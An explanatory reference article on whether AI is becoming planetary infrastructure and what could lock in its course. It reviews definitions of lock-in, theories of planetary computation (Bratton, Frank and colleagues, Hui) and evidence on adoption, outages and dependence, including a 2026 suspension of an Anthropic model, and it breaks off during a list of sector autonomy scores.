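# AI as planetary infrastructure: whether it becomes a layer civilisation depends on, and what would lock in its course

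## What do "civilisational layer" and "lock-in" mean?

A civilisational layer is a system that so many others depend on that removing it would stop basic functions of society. Electricity and writing are examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) could become another. Lock-in refers to a separate claim, that choices people make while AI spreads could fix the course of events for decades, centuries or far longer. Either could happen without the other. A society might depend on AI everywhere and still be able to redirect it at will, and a government might use AI to make itself impossible to remove while hospitals and banks ran much as before.

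Losing a chat service for a day disrupts a city far less than losing electricity. ChatGPT, the chat service of the US company OpenAI, failed for many users on 10 June 2025. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. At the peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests ended in errors, and the repair took the entire working day for most users, according to Tom's Guide (2025). Users could still write an email unaided, open a rival product or wait. When a city loses electricity, traffic signals and card terminals go dark, lifts stop between floors, and pumps no longer push water to the upper storeys. Anyone whose router has no power loses the chat service too. Hospitals switch to generators and have to monitor their fuel.

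A system is a civilisational layer if it meets three tests: wide reach, meaning much of society uses it; deep dependence, meaning much of what society does would stop without it; and low substitutability, meaning nothing else could take over before serious harm occurred. This is a working definition for this reference and has no official standing.

A technology can pass one of the tests and fail another. A hit video game has enormous reach, but almost nothing stops without it. Kidney patients depend completely on dialysis machines that most people never see. Whether a technology can be substituted also depends on how long the substitute has to last. A hospital generator, for example, can replace the grid only until its fuel runs out.

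User numbers are therefore a poor measure of dependence, which grows when people build a service into processes that run without them. The Standard's *ChatGPT restores service after login and loading outage* describes another failure, which halted automated workflows for many users and cut people off from their chat histories. When a chat window freezes, the person using it notices and does something else, but an automated process has no such fallback unless somebody built one.

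Rival AI services can substitute for one another only if they do not fail together. AI appears much better supplied with substitutes than a city with one power grid. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, finds that the number of companies developing AI models has grown and that prices have fallen, despite high costs of entry. But on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but a failure of all three at once unusual. Service came back within hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which means that other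 firms were running on its machines. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. The episode is weak evidence of fragility, but it shows why counting brands can overstate the number of independent suppliers.

The question of whether AI has a substitute is also ambiguous. It can mean whether one company's product can replace another's, or whether people or older software could go back to doing the work instead of AI. The test for a civilisational layer concerns the second meaning. Replacing AI altogether could be hard even if many companies competed to supply it.

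Some writers use "infrastructure" more loosely. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, treats the contemporary city as a double infrastructure, made up of the material city and an algorithmic layer whose scores, images and proposals increasingly influence municipal decisions. Influence alone does not meet the dependence test. Such a layer could shape which streets a council rebuilds, but the streets would still carry traffic if the software were switched off.

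### The basic terms of AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts using a lot of data. ChatGPT is a product built on such models. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a task. For example, when given a bug to fix, it opens the files, changes the code and runs the tests, rather than just explaining the fix.

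Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. It sits low in the stack, the layers that AI services run on, from energy and chips through data centres and models to the applications people see. Faults and bottlenecks can arise at any layer. A routing error and a computing centre failure look the same to a customer, but the computing centre failure can take down several companies' products.

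An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run. Users with a copy and enough compute can keep using it if the developer changes its prices or shuts down, whereas users of a closed model have access only as long as the developer or a partner provides it.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The idea overlaps with that of a civilisational layer but is not the same, because a technology can be useful almost everywhere for years before anything basic would stop without it.

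Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, following the wording in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). This standard is demanding, partly because of the price condition. A system that matched a skilled worker at ten times the worker's cost would not qualify. The definition does not require superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level. Many people use "AGI" for something weaker, so a forecast of it means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

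### From path dependence to lock-in

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its earlier steps as well as present conditions. Railway gauge is an example. George Stephenson's Liverpool and Manchester Railway copied the track width of coal tramways, other British lines copied Stephenson, and that width is now standard in most of the world. Spain, Russia and India began with broader track and still have it, though trains can run on either width.

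People sometimes use the phrase to mean only that history matters, which few would deny. The stronger claim is that small early events have disproportionate effects because something amplifies them. The usual reference in economics is Brian Arthur's work on how chance events early in a process can lock in its later course, and Douglass North extended this reasoning to institutions, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts.

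Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, but writers disagree about how strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the word for processes that make a choice difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves it for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models how people and AI systems influence one another's opinions, goes further and defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. A company that would need two years and a large budget to change its software supplier is locked in only under the first definition.

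The literature on the long-term future has its own dispute, and it concerns what kind of fact lock-in is.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He writes that "losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures", and counts among these extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. He treats lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

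Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and who still treats things such as the weather as random. If the definition used only our own uncertainty, a historian could "lock in" the future just by finding an informative document.

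In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but argues that "lock-in" is an awkward name for it because the term suggests there is no way out. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions: the effect could easily have failed to occur, it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future.

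A hypothetical council that rules the world under a constitution shows why the choice matters. Any member may propose an amendment, and the council can pass it by a show of hands. But every member is devoted to the constitution as it stands, and the council admits only people who share that devotion. It meets every year for a thousand years and never amends the constitution.

If lock-in means that change is almost impossible, we have to specify for whom. The council could change the constitution in an afternoon, but its subjects cannot change it at all. Ord clearly wants to include such regimes, since one of the dystopias he describes, as *What is lock-in?* summarises them, is a world that a small group wants and enforces on everybody else. Another is a world that its inhabitants misguidedly want, and "impossible" describes that case even less well, because nobody is preventing change. Finnveden,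 Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording because it requires specifying which beings have which options, which becomes hopeless when the beings are, say, machines designed to dislike certain changes.

By their own definition, lock-in clearly happened when the council took power, because several constitutions were possible before then and only one was likely afterwards. MacAskill agrees, provided the council might well have lost and its constitution makes the future better or worse. He regards rulers who could change their minds but never will as one of the central cases that any definition should cover.

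Proponents of the probability-based definition admit that it gives very different cases the same label. Suppose that a different society has debated its values for centuries and is now very unlikely to abandon them, but would still listen to a good objection. Under this definition, it is locked in just as the council is, or a dictator who acted on a whim. Calling something locked in, in this sense, is therefore not by itself a criticism. The definition also has no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction both come in degrees. MacAskill points out this lack of a threshold and takes it as a reason to treat path dependence as the basic idea.

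*What is lock-in?*, from the research group Formation Research, offers a more practical definition. It calls a feature locked in if it stays constant over a long interval, within error bounds that the researcher sets for each study. The pyramids of Giza qualify after some 4,500 years. This definition is measurable, but it only works in retrospect, so nobody could have applied it to the council in its first year. MacAskill also objects to defining lock-in as the persistence of a state. A lenient standard of persistence would count nearly everything as locked in, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck for ever in a cycle of boom and bust. A later Formation Research essay, *Here Are The Pathways*, concedes that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is easier to communicate.

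This report uses "lock-in" in a sense close to the probability-based view, to mean that alternatives which were once open have become very unlikely. A claim of lock-in also needs to specify what is locked in and for how long. In market lock-in, one technology or supplier keeps its position because adopters gain by choosing what others have chosen, or lose by switching. In belief lock-in, a population settles on beliefs that contrary evidence no longer shifts. In value lock-in, all powerful actors come to hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely to leave it. One can occur without the others. For example, a single company could dominate AI for a generation in a country where people still argue about facts and values.

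### How long is long?

Lock-in to a supplier is best measured in years. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although firms spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. Because the chips wear out or become outdated so quickly, their owners have frequent chances to buy something else. A supplier's hold on its customers can outlast the chips, however. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that firms are settling the structure of the market for AI applications now, while the long-run economics of the data centres that run those applications remain uncertain.

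A power plant that runs for thirty years will outlast at least ten generations of three-year chips, and its owners will want customers throughout. *Expert Assessment* says such long-lived, expensive assets have considerable inertia.

Institutions can last for centuries, partly because people can store and copy constitutions and scriptures unchanged (MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). The drafters' intentions are harder to preserve. Nobody can ask them what they would have thought of a later invention, so each generation of judges or clergy has to decide for itself.

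Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make some of the strongest claims, arguing that AGI would make it feasible for institutions to pursue fixed values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such institutions. MacAskill's threshold has no fixed length because it is a fraction of civilisation's lifespan. An effect lasting a thousand years covers a tenth of the life of a civilisation that survives for ten thousand years, but only a millionth of one that survives for a billion.

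These claims also differ in how anyone could check them. Contracts and market shares can show within a decade whether a supplier has kept its hold on the market. Written records go back roughly five thousand years, so no historical case is long enough to test a claim about a million years. The argument for that claim has to rest on what a technology that does not yet exist would make possible.

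## Can machine intelligence be a property of a planet?

A civilisational layer is a system that people depend on. Several scientists and philosophers make a more ambitious claim about technology on this scale: thinking, or at least computing, can be a property of the whole Earth, as climate is.

The idea is about a century old. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) traces it to the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who wrote of a "noosphere", from the Greek word for mind. Vernadsky held that living things, including microbes, had always engaged in some collective cognitive activity, but that it hardly affected the planet until people developed science and industry. The palaeontologist and theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the noosphere a religious meaning. Gardels's *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness* describes Teilhard's version as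 a collective realm of reason that would form once communication networks connected everyone. A coal-fired power station is evidence for Vernadsky's noosphere, because it is applied knowledge that alters the air, but not for Teilhard's, which requires minds to come together.

The US geologist Peter Haff proposed the "technosphere", a concept that gives mind a much smaller role. It consists of the linked systems of transport, communication, bureaucracy and so on that consume fossil fuels and other energy. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argues that the technosphere is partly autonomous and summarises its dynamics in six rules. One, the "rule of impotence", is that most humans cannot significantly influence large technological systems. He told HKW, a Berlin arts centre, that the technosphere depends completely on people and yet "we are in its grip". A critic at Gaian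 Systems objects that Haff champions the technosphere's interests as those of an autonomous force, when a humane technosphere is conceivable and perhaps achievable. Haff's rule also leaves more room for control than it seems to, because it applies only to *most* humans. A transport ministry, for example, can close a motorway.

### Bratton's Stack

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton gives the fullest account of computing at this scale. *The Black Stack* (Bratton, 2014) proposes treating power grids, data centres, city software and phones as parts of one "accidental megastructure" rather than as separate kinds of machine. He calls it The Stack, after the layered protocols of computer networks. It is broader than the AI stack defined earlier because it includes cities and users.

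The six layers are Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. Someone who hails a driverless taxi by phone relies on all of them. The passenger is a User, and the map and buttons on the screen are the Interface. The Address layer holds the identifiers that distinguish this phone, this car and this street corner from all others. The car drives through the City layer. A company's servers in the Cloud match the car to the passenger, and the Earth layer supplies the electricity and metals.

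Bratton makes claims about power at several of these layers. In the Cloud, companies have taken on jobs that states used to do, such as drawing maps and verifying people's identity, while states have begun to operate like platforms. He considers platforms a third kind of institution beside states and markets, because they set the rules centrally but let participants act as they like within them. At the Address layer, things without an address tend not to become data. A User is anything that can send purposeful signals through the system, so an algorithm, a tree with a sensor on it, and the driverless taxi carrying a passenger all qualify.

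"Accidental" means that nobody planned the whole. Engineers planned cables, chip factories and addressing standards in great detail, but for their own purposes, and later builders used what they found. This is plausible as history, but it is harder to say what would count against the larger theory, since Bratton writes that the Stack "both does and does not exist as such". In a later essay, *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation’s Next Phase*, he calls it a heuristic framework rather than a map.

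That essay, adapted from the tenth-anniversary edition of his book *The Stack*, makes two large revisions. One is that Bratton now describes several "Hemispherical Stacks" instead of a single Stack, with the United States, China, India and the European Union each building their own. He maintains that the splitting of world politics into several poles and the splitting of computing are the same event. That seems too strong, because a country can run its own identity system on foreign chips, and so seek political independence while still relying on other countries for hardware.

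The other revision concerns AI, which Bratton expects to replace the contents of every layer. *Everything's Computer!*, the programme text of Antikythera, the research group he directs, describes a shift from a Stack that arose by accident, largely with state funding, to overlapping systems that private companies fund and assemble strategically. If that is right, the word "accidental" describes the old Stack better than the new one.

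Bratton also says that the contents of any layer are meant to be replaceable while the whole stays intact. Every company now in the Stack could disappear and leave the layered arrangement in place, so turnover among suppliers would not show that the arrangement itself is easy to change.

### When would a planet count as intelligent?

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker set a stricter standard than Bratton does. They define planetary intelligence as acquiring and using collective knowledge at planetary scale, with that knowledge forming part of how the planet's connected systems work. The University of Rochester, where Frank teaches, reports that they call the work a "thought experiment".

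Frank and colleagues divide a planet's development into four stages. In an immature biosphere, life exists but does not strongly shape the planet's air, water and rock. Earth was like this in the Archean eon. In a mature biosphere, life and the planet change each other. Photosynthesising microbes, for instance, made oxygen abundant about 2.5 billion years ago, which allowed far more energetic forms of metabolism. In an immature technosphere, where Frank and colleagues place us, a civilisation pushes the planet into new states without regard to how they will affect the civilisation itself. In a mature technosphere, people would deliberately keep their activities within the planet's limits, and the combined system would last.

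The last two stages differ in more than intention. Frank and colleagues list five properties of planetary intelligence. The whole must have features that its parts lack, information must flow through networks, and that information must mean something to whatever responds to it. The planet must also be a complex adaptive system, in which many interacting agents create large patterns that influence the agents in turn. The fifth property is autopoiesis, or self-production, which means the system keeps making the conditions it needs to continue. Present civilisation has the first four to some degree but lacks the fifth, because it is degrading the stable climate in which it developed. They therefore rank today's Earth below the Earth of a mature biosphere, before there were any people, which shows how far their definition is from what most people mean by intelligence.

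They also offer a number that is meant to mark the boundary, taken from a climate model that Frank helped to build:

γ = (S × P × N) ÷ (B × ΔT)

S is how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, P is carbon dioxide output per person, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the range of temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, the civilisation alters the climate faster than natural processes such as rock weathering do. In one model run for an Earth-like planet, rising temperatures halve the population within three centuries. The run illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast, since the trouble starts around the year 2800.

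The formula does not measure knowledge. A society of subsistence farmers with no instruments would score far below 1 because P would be tiny. So a low γ can indicate that a civilisation is sustainable, but not that anyone understands the planet or is steering it. Frank and colleagues require both, but they quantify only sustainability.

A reply to the paper in Inference questions whether an atmosphere with oxygen is "smarter" than one without, and argues that there are too many ways of staying alive to rank on one scale. It also points out that maturity in biology leads to decline and death, which the four stages leave out. It adds that if mature technospheres last for billions of years, we might expect to have noticed one elsewhere. This argument is weaker, because it depends on civilisations spreading between stars or announcing their presence. Frank and colleagues suggest that a long-lived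 civilisation might use too little energy to stand out. The reply concludes that they have written a useful fiction, a myth that humanity may need.

### The case of climate change

Climate science comes closer than anything else to a planetary system of knowledge. Satellites, weather stations and ocean sensors supply current measurements, and ice cores extend the record to before instruments existed. Researchers combine these data in models of the atmosphere and oceans, which they run on supercomputers to simulate past, present and possible future climates. Comparing simulations with and without human emissions helps them estimate how much of the warming people have caused.

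Bratton's group calls the scientific idea of climate change "an epistemological accomplishment of planetary-scale computation", meaning that we could not have known of it otherwise. That claim needs qualifying, because Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But researchers needed sensors and computers to show that dangerous warming was under way, how fast it was happening and which regions it would hit.

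The system falls short on action. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off, but no climate model switches off a power station. The models' results go to governments, companies and voters, who have other things to pay for and often hope that somebody else will act first. Antikythera rightly notes that simulations do change behaviour, since people campaign and legislate now to prevent a future that the models project. A government that closes a coal plant because of a projection for 2050 has completed the loop from measurement to action, but a neighbouring government can read the same projection and still open a coal plant.

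The ozone layer shows that the loop between observing the planet and acting on what is observed can close. In 1985 British scientists using a ground-based instrument reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible, known as CFCs. Climate researchers have had far more computing power and time, but the response has been weaker, most likely because the task is bigger. Relatively few firms made CFCs and they could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Better knowledge of the planet did not determine how well people looked after it. Frank and colleagues call even the ozone response only "nascent" planetary intelligence, because individual governments still made the decisions.

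Having enough connections may not make a world think, and the climate case gives particular reason to doubt that it would make a world want something. Suppose three groups of countries with equal voting power accept the same forecast and have to choose a joint policy. Countries with plenty of wind power prefer cutting emissions, then building sea walls, then reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Coastal countries prefer sea walls, then reflection, then cuts. Hot inland countries prefer reflection, then cuts, then sea walls. Two of the three groups prefer cuts to sea walls, two prefer sea walls to reflection, and two prefer reflection to cuts. Whichever policy they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

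Frank and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Faster networks and better models would not change the three groups' situation. Countries can still negotiate a treaty, as they did over ozone, but they have to do the bargaining themselves.

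Machine intelligence could therefore be planetary in its physical extent and in what it measures without having any aim of its own at that scale. Civilisation can depend on a system that has no aims, as cities already depend on the electricity grid.

### Hui's objection

The philosopher Yuk Hui worries that the world will end up with too much in common. His *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017) describes globalisation as a largely one-sided process, in which technology and economic power gave one region's way of knowing universal status. "Cosmotechnics" is his word for the tie between a people's techniques and their view of the world and of right conduct. If one technical order spreads everywhere, it breaks those ties elsewhere, and people lose ways of living with technology that nobody may be able to reconstruct.

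Rice farmers in Bali, for example, long coordinated planting and flooding through a network of water temples. In the 1970s officials promoting new rice varieties urged them to plant as often as possible, and pests and water shortages followed. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer simulation that showed how the temple schedule had kept pests down while sharing out the water. The case could support either Hui, who could cite the temple system that officials nearly destroyed, or Bratton, who could cite the simulation that showed how it worked.

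Antikythera attacks a position that resembles Hui's, though it does not name him. It rejects as a crude reduction the idea that civilisations have essential "ways of being technological", one Western and one Chinese. It argues that rival blocs build similar platforms because technologies converge, much as unrelated animals evolve similar eyes, and not because one culture has imposed itself. In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton accepts that planetary computing may have come largely from Western science, but thinks that what it reveals will upset Western assumptions as well.

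The convergence argument works against anyone who expects a Chinese or Indian stack to embody a different relation to technology just because of where it is. It is less effective against Hui, because blocs that copy one another under competitive pressure may crowd out alternatives as thoroughly as a single empire would. Nor is Hui defending national stacks. In e-flux's *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty*, he asks for a framework that goes "beyond the question of territory", and elsewhere he says that thinking has to overcome the planetary condition rather than negate it. Much of the dispute is about what everyone has to share. Everyone can use the same figure for carbon dioxide in the air without farming in the same way. The hard cases are systems that both measure and instruct, such as farming software that analyses the soil and decides what to plant.

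### Description and hope

The satellites, cables and data centres exist, and people have made discoveries with them, but it is still a hope that they will help humanity govern the planet well. Bratton is fairly open about this gap. He writes in the same essay that commercial planetary computing mainly serves to model individual people and predict their next impulse. He would like to turn it towards ecological processes, as part of a deliberate "terraforming" of the Earth that also includes geoengineering. He says the vision for this has to come from the purposes people choose, since the infrastructure does not contain it.

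Frank and colleagues likewise say that their concept is partly aspirational. They ask for whom a civilisation would be sustainable, given how unequally people share the power to change the planet and the exposure to the results. They say a benevolent dictator would arguably not count as planetary intelligence, even if the planet did well, because the control would be local. Sara Walker, one of the three, goes further in an essay for OpenMind, suggesting that intelligent individuals may be a passing phase on the way to a collective intelligence that acts intentionally at global scale.

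Antikythera's programme text defines governance as a complex system's ability to sense, model and act back on itself, and concludes that planetary computation already is governance. The conclusion follows easily from that definition, but it does not mean that planetary computation governs well. Software that finds and blocks dissidents' messages across a whole country meets the definition, as does software that releases water from a reservoir before a flood. The same text calls the alignment of AI with human wants necessary in the short term but insufficient and even dangerous as a lasting norm, which leaves open whose standards anyone would use to judge whether such a system governed well.

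## How far has AI already become infrastructure?

AI comes closest to passing the first of the three tests for a civilisational layer, which is wide reach. More than a billion people and about a quarter of US businesses use it every week. Evidence for the other two tests, deep dependence and low substitutability, is much thinner. Most of it comes from asking people how losing AI would affect them, and very little comes from cases where they lost it.

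### Counting users

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. OpenAI had earlier announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The number doubled in eight months of 2025, then grew by about half over the next 14 months.

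These are a company's own figures, and a pupil who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts the same as a programmer who works with it all day. More than nine in ten users pay nothing, so their spending is no measure of how much they would miss ChatGPT.

The US Census Bureau has a long series on businesses' use of AI, from a survey it runs every two weeks, but the figures need careful reading because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. On 17 November the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", so the same bakery would answer yes.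 Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share was 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording, and most of that jump probably came from the change in wording.

Under the new question, the share rose to 24.6% by early October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the Bureau's question used that name from 19 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the next results, 24.2% of firms answered yes, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name confused people. But adoption may not have fallen, since the share saying yes among firms that answered yes or no rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

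Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Averaging six surveys up to October, Willison found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, against 21.1% of those with five to nine. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of workers employed at such firms. If one firm with 910 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, only a tenth of the firms use it, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The 32% includes workers who never use AI themselves.

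Other surveys find far more use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses whose owners had been through its training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but owners who sign up for business courses are unlikely to be typical. The Census figure is the lowest of the three, partly because it covers only the previous two weeks and gives a five-person firm the same weight as a very large one.

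Use also rises with income. In June 2025, 40.2% of US households making under $25,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.7% of those making $150,000 or more, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The surveys mostly cover rich countries, such as Czechia, where nearly three-quarters of large firms use AI, according to official statistics reported in Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base, but data on personal accounts cannot show whether firms and public services in poorer countries rely on AI.

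### Electricity and money

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey of power demand at a given moment, rather than energy used over a year. McKinsey put worldwide data-centre demand at about 60 gigawatts in 2023 and expected it to reach 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI taking around 70% of capacity. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so the growth alone would need the output of more than a hundred reactors.

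Customers are spending heavily too. Mediasat puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic's at $17 billion in its latest quarter, a combined total of more than $100 billion at an annual rate.

Neither electricity use nor revenue measures how much people depend on AI. High electricity use shows only that AI depends on the grid. Bitcoin mining also uses a lot of power, but hospitals and other essential services would keep running without it. Revenue is somewhat better evidence because people pay for what they value, but they also spend a lot on things they could do without, such as films.

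### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best evidence of dependence would come from taking AI away and seeing what stopped. The outages of June 2025 and September 2026 ended too quickly to reveal much, since most people could wait. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was a longer test.

On 12 June 2026, only days after Fable 5 went on the market, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic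 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, a problem Anthropic described as narrow. Access returned on 1 July.

Customers everywhere lost the two models but kept all of Anthropic's others, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. They could also switch to other companies. After a few days, hardly anyone can have built something on Fable 5 that they could not undo. The suspension therefore tested whether people could manage without the newest model, not without AI altogether. Apparently they managed, but the evidence is only an absence of reported harm, because there is no count of how many customers fell back on Opus 4.8, moved to a competitor or stopped work.

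The case is stronger evidence of how fast access can end. After one letter, the product became unavailable worldwide within about a day, even to Americans, though the order was aimed at foreigners. If Fable 5 had been running payrolls and hospital bookings for two years, the 19 days without it would have been much more disruptive.

Fable 5 also came back in a reduced form. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a temporary cap on subscribers' use and a new filter on sensitive requests, which Anthropic warned might catch some legitimate coding tasks. BridgeMind, a group that tests models on programming, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, and complained that the safeguards kept redirecting tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores. If they are roughly right, customers who asked for Fable 5 were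 often getting another model under that name.

A week later Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. After complaints, it let existing subscribers keep the model until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An Anthropic engineer suggested that the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". Within a month, a government order, a safety filter and a shortage of computing capacity had each restricted Fable 5 or threatened to.

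### How hard is it to switch?

Someone who uses AI to polish emails can switch models by opening another tab, but switching takes more work for a firm that sorts insurance claims with AI. Connecting the firm's program to a new model can be as simple as changing the address to which it sends requests. Most of the work is in repeating tests, because the new model will misread different claims, and rewriting instructions that the firm had tuned to the old model.

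AI agents could make switching providers harder for individuals as well. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are always on and monitor a user's email and calendar for changes the user may have missed. They can sign in to websites with permission and pay for things once the user confirms. Anyone switching to a rival would have to set up this access again.

Solid figures on how long firms take to change models, or what it costs them, are hard to find, but executives' worries are better documented. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries and found that 62% were concerned about depending on foreign AI and computing providers, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026). Some are considering regional suppliers or running AI on their own machines, which would reduce their dependence on foreign providers but leave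 them just as dependent on AI.

In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of small firms using AI said that limiting their access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in that answer, and a firm can grow more slowly without closing. Firms might also say the same about a tool they could replace.

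Habits may be a better sign of how far AI has become infrastructure. In a British Standards Institute survey covered by ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, 57% of business leaders said AI had become the default where they would once have asked a colleague. For now they can usually still ask the colleague, but they will depend on AI if the colleague leaves or forgets how to do the work.

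### Adoption without much effect

AI use can spread widely before output changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI greatly increased coding activity but increased software releases much less. This is probably because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, and writing code faster does little to speed up those tasks.

Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap across whole firms. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

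Later surveys differ on whether AI is reducing jobs. More than half of the leaders in the British Standards Institute survey said AI was helping to reduce headcount, but 84% of the AI users in Goldman Sachs's August survey reported no change in their workforce. Both could be right, since Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses, which have fewer people to cut.

Even if AI has added little so far, losing it could be disruptive once people can no longer work the old way. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, recalls that electricity transformed factories when owners rearranged their buildings around many separate electric motors, not when they merely replaced their steam engines. After that, they could hardly have gone back to steam. By this reasoning, the best early sign of dependence on AI is how many organisations have rearranged themselves around it, and so far few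 have. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and in the Deloitte survey, 15% had substantially or completely redesigned jobs around it.

Nogay tries to put numbers on the process. An autonomy score from 0 to 1 averages how far a system decides alone, acts alone, adapts in real time and modifies itself. A second score, for coupling, multiplies three quantities: how far AI has penetrated energy infrastructure, how much it depends on data infrastructure, and how firmly it sits in physical systems. Multiplying means that a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The product of autonomy and coupling is meant to show how close a sector is to running on AI:

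- manufacturing: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- smart electricity grids: 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49
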